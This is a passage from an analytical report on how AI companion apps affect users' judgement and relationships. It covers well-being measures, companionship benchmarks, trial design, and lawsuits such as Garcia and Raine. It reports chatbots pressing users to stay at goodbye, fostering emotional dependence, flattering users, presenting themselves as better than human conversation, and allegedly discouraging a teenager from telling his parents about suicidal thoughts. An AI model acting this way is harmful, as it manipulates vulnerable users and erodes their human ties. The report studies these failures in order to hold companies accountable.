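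None of the three grounds would justify taking the companion away or telling him how to spend his Thursdays. If the company stopped the messages and he still preferred to stay in, it would have little to answer for on grounds of harm or loyalty, but it would still need a plan for what happens to him if the service closes.

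## Measuring agency and human connection instead of retention

If a company switched off a companion's messages for a random group of users, comparing retention would show only whether those users came back as often as everyone else. To be accountable for how the companion affects users' judgement and their ties with other people, the company needs to measure both, and an outside body needs a reason to trust the measurements.

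### What a replacement must do

A replacement for retention should track how a companion affects people, not how much they use it. A cap on minutes would be no better than a target, because two hours a night may help a man recovering from surgery and harm a student who is avoiding her friends. The measure should also be hard to improve without making users better off. Outsiders must be able to check it, which rules out a "flourishing score" with a secret formula. It should not require the company to learn more about people's lives than they want to share.

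Accurately measuring how an AI companion affects users' relationships conflicts with protecting their privacy. A detailed diary of someone's friendships would capture the effect well but reveal a great deal about them and their friends. A test that anyone can run on the chatbot invades nobody's privacy, but it measures only the chatbot's replies, and the same reply can affect two people differently. A company will therefore need several measures.

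### Questions for users

Psychologists already have short, well-tested questionnaires for much of what matters.

| Subject | Questionnaire | Questions and scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Three-item UCLA Loneliness Scale | How often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated; from 3 (least lonely) to 9 |
| Social contact | Six-item Lubben Social Network Scale | How many relatives and friends people hear from monthly, can confide in and could ask for help; from 0 to 30, with a score below 12 suggesting a risk of isolation |
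| Satisfaction with life | Satisfaction with Life Scale | Agreement with five statements; from 5 to 35 |
| Flourishing | PERMA Profiler | 23 questions, mostly on positive emotion, absorption in activities, relationships, meaning and accomplishment; each from 0 to 10 |

Anderson and colleagues recommend the last two for studies of AI advice, along with questions about the particular decision. They suggest following up days or weeks later, and only with people who have agreed to it.

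Dependence on a companion is harder to measure because no questionnaire for it is as well established. Besides separation distress, Kirk and colleagues measured three signs of attachment in their trial: reliance (wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and acting on its advice), feeling understood, and feeling comfortable sharing personal information. Warm models raised reliance by about 3 points out of 100, feeling understood by 10 and comfort with sharing by 2.

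The largest increase was in feeling understood, which a company could easily advertise as a success. The gap in reliance between people who discussed personal matters and people who discussed politics grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth, so a survey in the first week would have understated it.

### What users do

A company can use its own records to measure how easily people can leave. It could report how long people stay after saying goodbye, how often the companion messages them again after they leave, and how many screens they go through to cancel. An auditor can check the last figure by cancelling a subscription.

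Measuring regret requires asking users, for example, whether they would rather have spent more time with the companion last week, less, or the same. The company could also let users choose a time to stop each evening and count how often they pass it, which would judge the product by the user's own standard. It would also have to report how many people use this setting, so that it couldn't improve the figure by hiding the setting. Some people will pass their limit for good reasons, but this should happen equally often in two randomly assigned groups.

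The same approach works for some effects on judgement. A month after someone asks a companion whether to confront a colleague, the company could ask whether they would make the same decision again. But this misses people who still hold a false belief, so it is also useful to examine what the companion says.

### Tests of the chatbot

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests six chatbot behaviours with 500 invented requests each: asking clarifying questions, respecting the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. Each reply starts with ten points, and another model deducts points for listed faults. In the boundaries test, a user proposes a relationship, such as a romantic one. The chatbot loses points if it agrees, promises something it can't do or fails to mention the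 danger of emotional dependence.

Across the 25 models that Sturgeon and colleagues tested, average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for respecting users' values. On social boundaries, three Claude 3.5 models scored about 90%, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that developers may have incentives to stop building models that refuse close relationships. Anthropic may also have decided that such refusals were unhelpful, and the scores don't show which explanation is right. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some people would think it appropriate for a companion product to agree to be a user's companion. A fall this sharp is a good reason to ask a company what it changed, but it doesn't prove that users are worse off.

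In *INTIMA*, which focuses on companionship, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) drew 31 themes, such as grief, love and preferring the chatbot to people, from Reddit posts about ChatGPT and turned them into 368 messages. A model then rates each reply to these messages for two kinds of traits, which can appear together: those that reinforce companionship, such as flattery or encouraging the user to keep talking, and those that maintain boundaries, such as suggesting human support.

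Kaffee and colleagues tested four models, and all of them reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries, Gemma-3 most and Phi-4 least. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users described a relationship with it, but it and Gemma-3 set the fewest boundaries when users disclosed a vulnerability. The researchers find it most concerning that boundaries weakened as users became more vulnerable. Their labels can't show that this is harmful, however, because someone in grief may need comfort more than a reminder that the chatbot is software.

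Building Humane Technology, a Silicon Valley collective, gave 15 models 800 prompts on subjects like body image and unhealthy attachment in its HumaneBench test, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*. The models behaved acceptably by default. When instructed to disregard people's interests, 67% became harmful, and only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept behaving well, ForkLog reports. Companion apps often run on another company's model but follow instructions written by the app's maker, so a model's good score does not guarantee that a companion built on it will behave well.

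#### The 2026 successor

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) adapted 26 sets of tests, including HumanAgencyBench and HumaneBench, and ran them on ten models in October 2026. A simulated user talks to the model for up to six turns, rather than sending one message, and presses it to misbehave. Another model then judges whether a particular behaviour occurred. The table gives the average results for the ten models.

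| Tests | Helpful behaviour present | Harmful behaviour absent |
|---|---|---|
| HumanAgencyBench, adapted | 72.7% | 45.8% |
| HumaneBench, adapted | 64.4% | 34.0% |
| Emotional Dependence | 62.8% | 35.0% |
| All 26 sets | 68.7% | 53.1% |

The models differed more in avoiding harm than in being helpful. GPT-5.6 Terra avoided harmful behaviour in 68.4% of the relevant conversations, compared with 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5 did best at avoiding behaviour that encourages emotional dependence, at 59.7%.

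Longer conversations also exposed failures that a single reply would not have shown. One simulated user complained about a sister who gave unwanted advice. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding, but under pressure it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

Most strikingly, the models avoided inviting the user to keep talking in only 1.7% of conversations. The study tested each behaviour in just 60 conversations (three situations, two age groups and ten models), so 1.7% is one conversation. Each model had only six, far too few to rank models on a single behaviour. Experts judged that about 71% of a sample of the simulated users applied significant or extreme pressure, so the results do not show how often these behaviours occur in ordinary use.

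The judge was GPT-5.6 Luna, which was also one of the ten models tested and came second to Terra, another OpenAI model. A majority of outside experts agreed with its judgement in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. This suggests the judge is generally reliable, but it doesn't rule out a small bias towards OpenAI models.

In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot's reply depends on what the user confided earlier. They matched how personal the current message was but varied the conversation before it. The models' replies changed with that history, particularly in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view of the situation. The changes grew with the amount of earlier confiding and often lasted for several turns after the user had returned to small talk. A company's companion could therefore pass a test made of opening messages but behave differently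 with the users who had confided in it most.

None of these benchmarks shows what happens to users. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* acknowledges that passing a test of support for agency does not show that anyone becomes more autonomous. Kirk and colleagues' trial provides evidence of how one trait, relationship-seeking, affects users, and other benchmark scores need the same kind of evidence.

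### Giving some users a less relationship-seeking companion

A company can get that evidence by randomly assigning users to its usual companion or to a less relationship-seeking version, then following both groups for a year. The second version could keep the humour and patience but stop claiming to miss people. Abruptly changing companions that people already love would be cruel, so the company should assign new users, or existing users who have volunteered and know what might change.

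Such a trial needs many people if the effect is small. For two equal groups, the number needed in each is roughly:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power). For *d* = 0.05, this gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.0025, or about 6,300 people per group.

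| Difference to detect (standard deviations) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 0.005 | 630,000 |

If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of two points, an average difference of 0.05 standard deviations is only a tenth of a point. But the same average could mean that a tenth of users became lonelier by half a standard deviation while nobody else changed, which would matter a great deal on a service with millions of users.

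If only one user in 100 was affected that badly, the average difference would be 0.005, and the company would need 630,000 people per group to detect it. If it could identify those users in advance, about 63 per group would be enough. Companies should therefore report results separately for people who are likely to be at risk, such as the recently bereaved and the heaviest users. They should choose these groups before seeing the results, since testing 20 groups at the 5% level would produce one false alarm on average if the companion had no effect.

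A company would need to enrol even more people to allow for those who don't answer the final survey. If 63% failed to return, as in Zhang and colleagues' study of Character.AI users, it would have to enrol about 17,000 people per group to end up with 6,300. Asking everyone the same questions at the start would let the company adjust for starting scores, which roughly halves the number needed if those scores have a correlation of 0.7 with final scores.

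Academics can rarely recruit 34,000 people, and even Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial had only about 2,000. A company with millions of users could easily enrol that many, so it has little excuse for not knowing whether its design has an effect of this size.

#### What 43,000 cases per million would mean

Kirk and colleagues report a number needed to harm of 23, which means one extra case for every 23 people exposed to a warm model instead of a cold one, or about 43,000 per million. A "case" is someone who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. It is not a diagnosis, which would require a severity threshold and evidence that the problem was disrupting the person's life.

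The figure also may not apply to real products. The researchers paid people to return every weekday, so some bored participants probably kept using a companion they would otherwise have deleted, which could make the figure too high. It could also be too low, because people who choose a companion may become more attached than paid participants and may use it for years. The trial also compared clearly warm models with clearly cold ones, while a company might be choosing between two versions that differ much less. The 43,000 figure therefore doesn't reliably predict what a company would find in its own trial, though it is a good reason to run one.

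### Training a chatbot for well-being

Companies could also use measures of well-being to train their chatbots. In an August 2026 position paper, Anderson and colleagues argue that today's training settles three questions by default: when to judge success, whose interests count and how much guidance to give.

Developers currently train chatbots by judging success at the end of each reply. Suppose someone repeatedly asks a chatbot why the person they are dating has gone quiet. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. After weeks of such answers, the user may have put off facing the truth, but no rating of a single reply would penalise the chatbot for that. Anderson and colleagues want developers to judge the conversations as a whole, including whether the user later felt clearer or regretted the delay.

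A chatbot may satisfy a user while encouraging them to treat someone else badly, which raises the question of whose interests count. Anderson and colleagues would add limits on harm to others and check whether a chatbot affirms some groups of people more than others. For guidance, they propose a choice between the roles of concierge, collaborator and coach.

They describe three kinds of training signal. The one that needs the fewest resources scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. The second needs more resources and trains a model to predict how a conversation will turn out. The third needs the most because it compares whole series of conversations by their later results, which requires following people over time.

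Companies are most likely to adopt the signal that is easiest to collect, but it has the weakest connection to people's lives. Anderson and colleagues accept that researchers would first have to check it against real outcomes. They also respond to the objection that measures of well-being are too noisy and intrusive to train on, arguing that companies already optimise for engagement, which also affects people's lives but receives no such scrutiny. That is a fair reply to anyone defending engagement, but a poorly chosen measure of well-being could still do harm.

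### When a measure becomes a target

In January 2018, Facebook changed its news feed to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". The company argued that exchanges with friends and relatives were better for people than passive scrolling, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

Facebook chose which posts to promote by giving points to the interactions it expected each post to produce. According to internal documents reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2021, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. The company adjusted these scores for how closely the people were connected.

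People also write long comments when they are angry. Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it spread well under the new system. Some European parties told the company they had shifted towards negative messages. The Journal also reported that Facebook had hoped to reverse a decline in engagement, and that Zuckerberg resisted some proposed fixes because they might reduce engagement.

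Comments may have been a reasonable sign of a worthwhile exchange until Facebook started rewarding them. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. The reward encourages every way of raising the number, including ways unrelated to the original purpose.

Measures for AI companions could fail in the same way. A company rewarded for low loneliness scores could survey users right after a pleasant conversation, when loneliness briefly falls. One rewarded for suggesting human support could add "remember to reach out to friends" to every message. Such additions might achieve little. Gemini's reply about the sister included a disclaimer that it lacked human empathy, but still presented Gemini as better than a human conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to optimise for their scores.

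A company could train its companion on one set of measures while an outside body judged it on another. The outside body could keep some tests secret and change them regularly, much as schools don't give pupils the exam questions in advance. It also helps to measure results the company can't easily control. Getting thousands of people to spend more time with their friends a year later is much harder than getting a chatbot to mention friends.

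### Whose answers are missing, and what it costs to get them

People don't always report their own lives accurately. They may be embarrassed to admit that they are lonely, forget how many hours they spent with others, or defend a companion they love. In a trial comparing two versions of a companion, these errors make the results less precise, but they don't favour either version if both versions affect them equally. A warmer companion may bias the results by making people answer more generously. Questions about people's lives, such as how often they saw friends, are less prone to this bias than questions about the companion, and the companion itself should not ask them.

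Early answers are also misleading, because the appeal of a warm chatbot fades, as Kirk and colleagues found.

Users who leave are harder to measure. Suppose a companion makes 200 of its 1,000 new users miserable, and 150 of them quit within a month, along with 200 contented users. A survey of the remaining 650 would find 50 who were miserable, or about 8% instead of 20%. The companion would appear to have improved because unhappy users had left. Zhang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by recruiting through a separate website. Of the 439 people who answered their second survey, 108 had stopped using chatbots, and a survey inside the app would have missed them all. A company should therefore ask new users for permission to contact them later, and count everyone it assigned to a version, including those who quit.

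Measuring well-being can also turn into surveillance. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions, so companion companies may already hold intimate details. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a chatbot optimised for well-being should watch for signs like repeated requests for reassurance, rising distress and lost sleep. Watching for these signs might help someone in trouble, but a list of users who are lonely and sleeping badly would also be useful to an advertiser or the team that decides when to offer a subscription.

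But a company does not have to monitor everyone. A trial with two groups of 6,300 people needs answers from only 12,600, even if millions use the product. An independent research body could collect the answers, give the company only group averages and then delete the individual responses. Taking part should be voluntary, as Anderson and colleagues propose. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the researchers should report how many people declined and whether those people used the companion more or less than the volunteers did. Some bias will remain, but that is better than forcing people to answer questions about their friendships.

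### Who should measure

Only the company can assign different versions to its users and follow them for a year. It also has the most to lose from a bad result, and can quietly abandon a study that is going badly. It should therefore publish the questions, the groups and the method of analysis before the trial starts, and give an independent auditor access to the full results. The auditor would confirm that the assignment was random, that nobody dropped inconvenient users and that the published figures match the data.

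Outside raters can test a product without the company's permission. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, did this with ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced in August 2026 with a promise that it would act less like a friend. In October, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by Common Sense Media, rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The chatbot refused explicit sexual role-play, as promised. But when the testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, the parent received no alert.

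The assessment also found that ChatGPT's teen version had largely dropped follow-up questions but still used other language inviting teenagers to keep talking, even in a crisis, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). OpenAI disputed the findings and said the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work.

The missing alerts show why outsiders should test finished products. ImpactBench tests models without the apps around them, so it could not have detected that alerts failed to reach parents. But testers posing as teenagers cannot determine how many real teenagers are worse off. The "unacceptable" rating also depends on how much risk to tolerate, and parents may reasonably disagree about that. The rating is strongest where it compares the product with OpenAI's promises.

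Raters need scrutiny too. ImpactBench tests Google's models and is supported by Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm. The published results do not suggest favouritism, since Gemini 3.7 Flash came sixth of the ten models for helpful behaviour, and readers can inspect the conversations behind each score. ImpactBench also summarises each model in an "AI Nutrition Label", with separate grades for the benefits it promotes and the harms it avoids. Like a food label, it describes the product but cannot show whether the people who use it come to harm, so someone also has to follow those people.

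### A sample scorecard

An accountable company could publish a page like this one each year, whether or not the law required it. The figures are invented. They describe a companion app 12 months after the company randomly assigned new users to one of two versions. In each group, 6,300 people answered the survey, including people who had quit the app. An outside rater ran the goodbye test using 200 conversations for each version.

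| Measure | Usual version | Less relationship-seeking version | Difference (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, from 3 to 9 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 (±0.07) |
| Hours a week with other people in person | 11.5 | 12.1 | −0.6 (±0.35) |
| Feel uneasy without it but no longer enjoy it | 6% | 4% | +2 points (±0.8) |
| Wish they had spent less time on it | 24% | 17% | +7 points (±1.4) |
| Goodbyes answered with pressure to stay | 12% | 1% | +11 points (±5) |
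| Still using it | 30% | 27% | +3 points (±1.6) |

If the company looked at only the last row, it would keep the usual version. If it looked at the other rows too, it would have to explain why gaining three more users in every 100 is worth it when seven more regret their time, two more show signs of dependence, and the average person spends about half an hour less each week with other people. It could fairly point out that its users are no lonelier. The pressure at goodbye would be harder to defend, since the company could remove it without making the companion less warm.

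## Holding companies liable in court

A company that does not publish such a scorecard may still have to explain its design in court. People who believe a chatbot injured them or caused a relative's death can sue under rules that courts developed for cars, drugs and power tools. Families and American states have asked courts to apply those rules to chatbots since 2024. So far, judges have mostly ruled on whether the cases can go ahead.

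### Negligence and defective design

Negligence concerns how a company behaved. The plaintiff must prove that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused a kind of injury that the law compensates.

Judges sometimes explain "reasonable precautions" with a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

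*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose an app has a million users, and its companions' pleas for users to stay cause one extra breakdown a year for every 50,000 users, or 20 in total. If each breakdown costs the person $100,000, the expected loss is $2 million a year. If switching to plain goodbyes would cost the company $300,000 a year, the company is negligent if it doesn't use them. These numbers are invented, and courts rarely calculate negligence this literally. The probability of harm, *P*, may be unknown unless the company has measured it.

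Under product liability law, even a careful manufacturer can be liable if its design is defective. *The platform is the product*, a SCOCAblog article on Californian law, traces this rule to judges who thought manufacturers could prevent injuries, or insure against them, more easily than customers could. California has two tests for a defective design: whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits, taking into account the feasibility and cost of a safer alternative.

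Under the second test, a plaintiff in California must show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Many other states require the plaintiff to prove that a safer design was feasible.

Plaintiffs could find it easier to prove that a safer design was possible for an AI companion than for most products, because companion companies can run A/B tests. Someone suing a carmaker may need an engineer to design a better car, but a companion company may already have built the safer version, tested it on thousands of users and rejected it because fewer of them came back.

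### A plea to stay

Suppose a 24-year-old nurse says goodnight to her AI companion at eleven. It replies that it will be lonely without her, and she stays until two. This happens most nights for six months. She makes mistakes at work, loses her job and needs treatment for depression.

She could probably show that the company failed to take a reasonable precaution. A neutral goodbye would cost the company little, and at least one companion app used only neutral goodbyes when De Freitas and colleagues tested it. A competent developer should have known about the problem since 2025, when they published their audit. The same facts would help her show that a safer design was available.

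Causation would be harder to prove. Her chat history might show that she tried to leave and stayed after each plea. But in the experiments on farewells, even the most effective reply kept people only about a minute and a half longer, so she would need evidence that the pleas had a much stronger effect on her. She would also have to show that the late nights led to her depression. The company could argue that she was already depressed and stayed up because she couldn't sleep.

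Courts routinely compensate lost wages and medical bills like hers. If she had only been tired and wished she had gone to bed, she would probably get nothing. Negligence law generally does not compensate people for regret, and it restricts claims for emotional harm without physical injury.

### The Garcia case

The best-known ruling on an AI companion company came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he became addicted to the app within a couple of months, grew withdrawn and left his school basketball team. One character allegedly asked him to stay faithful to it and ignore romantic interest from other women.

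In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of her claims to go ahead (*Order*, 2025). At this stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The judge therefore made no finding about what caused Sewell's death.

She did find that the defendants owed a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She dismissed a claim that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, partly because she did not consider the alleged conduct outrageous enough.

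The parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had settled, according to its order on a dispute over legal fees (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*, 2026). The court closed the case that month and dismissed it in October. Because of the settlement, the court never decided whether the app was defective or whether it contributed to the death. Other judges can cite the 2025 order but do not have to follow it.

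### Whether a chatbot is a product

Character.AI argued that product liability could not apply because its app was not a product. The judge held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. Possible defects included the lack of age checks and of ways to report problems. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the judge accepted that conversations may have harmed Sewell, but reasoned that the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible.

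The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction between the app and its expression illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. He also thinks design choices are a form of expression. A missing age check is clearly a design feature, but his criticism is especially strong for AI companions because a companion's plea for the user to stay is both a sentence and a result of how the company trained its model.

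The distinction can still be useful if courts apply it to patterns in a model's behavior. A plaintiff can challenge a company's decision to keep a model that regularly pleads with people who say goodbye, without asking the court to judge any one sentence. In the part of the order on Google's liability, the judge treated the model's human-like manner as an alleged defect, which is close to saying that a company can be liable for how it designs a relationship.

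Other courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. According to SCOCAblog, a California judge held in *K.G.M. v. Meta* that social media platforms are services, partly because each person uses them differently. A federal court hearing similar cases decided that particular features could count as products. In a case against Snapchat, a third court called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy". Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* describes a shift towards asking whether a particular feature works like something that product liability already covers.

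SCOCAblog argues that software is a product if it replaces a professional's judgement with a mass-produced system. On that reasoning, a companion would be a product because no employee decides what to write to each user, even though adapting its replies to each user makes it look more like a service than a news feed does.

### Whether its replies are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech, including through court-awarded damages. Character.AI argued that its users had a right to receive its chatbots' words. The judge allowed the company to raise its users' rights, but was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. The judge replied that the Supreme Court had protected games because they communicate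 ideas through devices like dialogue and plot, and that the company had not explained how its characters do the same.

Goldman thinks this is plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech, and that the real question is who is speaking. In its discussion of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, calls the judge's analysis cursory. The case ended before a higher court could resolve the matter.

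The critics are probably right that a chatbot's replies are speech in the ordinary sense, but that would not defeat every claim, because people can already be liable for some speech, such as fraud and defamation. Goldman himself is uncomfortable with a defence based on the rights of a listener who was allegedly addicted to the speech.

If courts treat a companion's replies as protected speech, plaintiffs will have a stronger case against features that don't consist of words, such as late-night notifications or a hidden cancel button. A court that orders a company to make its companions less needy is in effect restricting what the companions may say. But much of people's attachment to a companion comes from what it says, so a strong speech defence would protect the designs that most encourage attachment.

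### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects an online service from being treated as the publisher of content someone else provided. It lets a forum host millions of posts without being liable for each one. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own model, so the protection is hard to apply to them. In *Garcia*, the defendants relied mainly on the arguments about speech and products.

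The defence is more plausible for characters that users write. If a user creates and publishes a cruel character, the platform can argue that the cruelty came from that user. Garcia anticipated this argument by alleging in the complaint that custom characters depend mainly on Character.AI's own programming and training data.

Even companies that carry other people's posts have had trouble using Section 230 as a defence when plaintiffs challenge their platforms' design. In November 2025, a Californian judge again refused to let it shield social media companies from claims that their platforms harm young users (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*).

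### Whether something else caused the harm

Companies sued over a death can argue that the person was already ill, that others failed to help, or that the death was the person's own act. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the death. Many courts make exceptions, for instance when the defendant could have foreseen the suicide.

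In *Raine v. OpenAI*, both sides use the same conversations as evidence. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents about them, and that OpenAI had added human-like features that made users emotionally attached. OpenAI denies responsibility. It argues that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT and broke its terms of use, and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

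The history OpenAI cites is relevant, but the company could still be liable, because a chatbot need not be the only cause of a death. The referrals are better evidence for OpenAI. But if the chatbot also urged him to keep his thoughts from his family, as his parents allege, a jury could reasonably decide that the referrals were not enough.

Companies can foresee some kinds of harm more easily than others. Another lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned. That argument is less convincing for emotional dependence, which OpenAI has studied.

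### The suits against OpenAI and Character.AI

In *Order Re* (2026), issued on 3 February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge agreed to coordinate 12 Californian suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, and paused them until a trial judge took over. The Raines had opposed coordination, which other plaintiffs had requested in a petition alleging that ChatGPT's design fostered psychological dependency. The petition listed ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery, insistence on continuing conversations, and constant availability "capable of supplanting human relationships". Researchers have linked most of these features to attachment, but the plaintiffs still have to prove how the features affected them.

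OpenAI also tried to stop a federal wrongful death suit, arguing that the coordinated cases should come first. A judge refused in April 2026, the Daily Journal reports. He said that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks a company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. He did not rule on whether OpenAI was liable.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports thirteen more suits, filed on 13 and 14 October 2026. Eight came from the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, after Florida brought a similar case in June. Four came from individuals over alleged harm from OpenAI's products, and their lawyers expect those cases to join the coordinated group. The remaining suit is a proposed class action about children's data.

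The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. Most of their examples involve physical danger, such as encouragement of violence or bad medical advice, but they also allege that the products harm critical thinking. They cite sycophancy and simulated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependence. This allegation is close to the claim that companies design relationships, but it is part of a broader case about misleading promises.

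Kentucky's suit against Character.AI is partly about data, according to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026). The state alleges that the company collected information from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. It also alleges that the company used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this.

| Case | Main allegation | Position in early December 2026 |
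|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | The app's design led to a boy's death | Settled in January, dismissed in October |
| *Raine* and 11 coordinated cases | ChatGPT's design caused deaths and psychological harm | Pending |
| Nine states against OpenAI | OpenAI misled people about safety | Pending; Florida filed in June, the others in October |
| Four individuals against OpenAI | OpenAI's products harmed them | Pending; filed in October |
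| Proposed class action against OpenAI | OpenAI acquired children's data improperly | Pending; filed in October |
| Kentucky's suit against Character.AI | The company misused children's data | Allegations unproven; the company is in bankruptcy |

### The social media trials

In March 2026, a California jury found in *K.G.M. v. Meta* that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. The plaintiffs won only on negligence because the judge had rejected their product liability claims before trial. She thought negligence was more adaptable, and compared using product law to fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole".

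Meta reached a settlement with state attorneys general in August, the month the states' federal case against it was due for trial, so the case did not produce a comparable precedent. The judge had mostly refused to decide the case without a trial and planned to use an advisory jury, whose verdict would not bind the court, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*.

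The *K.G.M.* verdict helps people suing companion companies because it shows that a jury can hold a company responsible for features that keep people using a product, even when the company did not write the content. A companion company has more control over the content, because its own model produces the replies. The verdict also makes the dispute over whether an app legally counts as a product less urgent, since plaintiffs can win without resolving it.

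*K.G.M.* applies less well to AI companions where speech is concerned. Infinite scroll and autoplay work without words, so a court can fault them without judging what anyone said. A companion's affection is harder to separate from its speech. *K.G.M.* is also a single trial verdict, which does not bind courts in other cases, and it concerned young people who said they had suffered serious conditions such as depression and eating disorders. A contented adult who sees less of his friends would have a much weaker case.

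### When the company runs out of money

Plaintiffs who win a lawsuit recover little if the company can't pay. Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Two years earlier, it had announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed its technology and rehired its founders. Garcia's complaint alleged that this deal left "a shell of a company".

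The company announced the auction's two winning bids on 2 December. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid for the app, brand and AI models at more than $32 million. The buyer is Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which an investment fund set up in November, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims the company owns. Neither sale is final, and the court will consider both at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

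#### What injured users can recover

Bankruptcy automatically pauses most private lawsuits against a company. Injured users can file claims with the bankruptcy court, but lenders with security over the company's assets and the costs of the bankruptcy case are usually paid first. States can generally continue suits that enforce consumer protection law, though they cannot collect money outside the bankruptcy process.

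Only $24.7 million of the winning bid for the app is cash, according to a report on the auction by The News International (2026). With Disney's $20 million, the sales would raise at most about $45 million in cash, less than the company's existing debts. If courts also upheld $100 million in injury claims, and every creditor were paid the same proportion of what they were owed, each would receive about 30 cents on the dollar. A family with a $5 million award would get about $1.5 million. This estimate ignores legal fees and assumes that no lenders have priority, so the real share would be lower.

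The buyer does not normally pay what the bankrupt company still owes to the people it injured. Character.AI asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer can agree to take on particular debts, but otherwise existing claims usually attach to the money from the sale and do not pass to the buyer. Few people would bid without this rule. But it also lets the same companion keep talking to the same users while people it has already injured have no claim against its new owner. People injured later by the new owner's conduct could still sue that owner.

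Injured users may do better by suing a company other than the app's maker. In *Garcia*, the judge allowed claims that Google had supplied a component of the app and had knowingly assisted wrongdoing. Liability for supplying a component could extend to developers when another company builds a harmful companion on their models. Goldman warns that developers might then stop letting others use those models. That would be a real drawback, but without such liability a small company could take the risks and go bankrupt when people sued.

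#### What happens to their conversations

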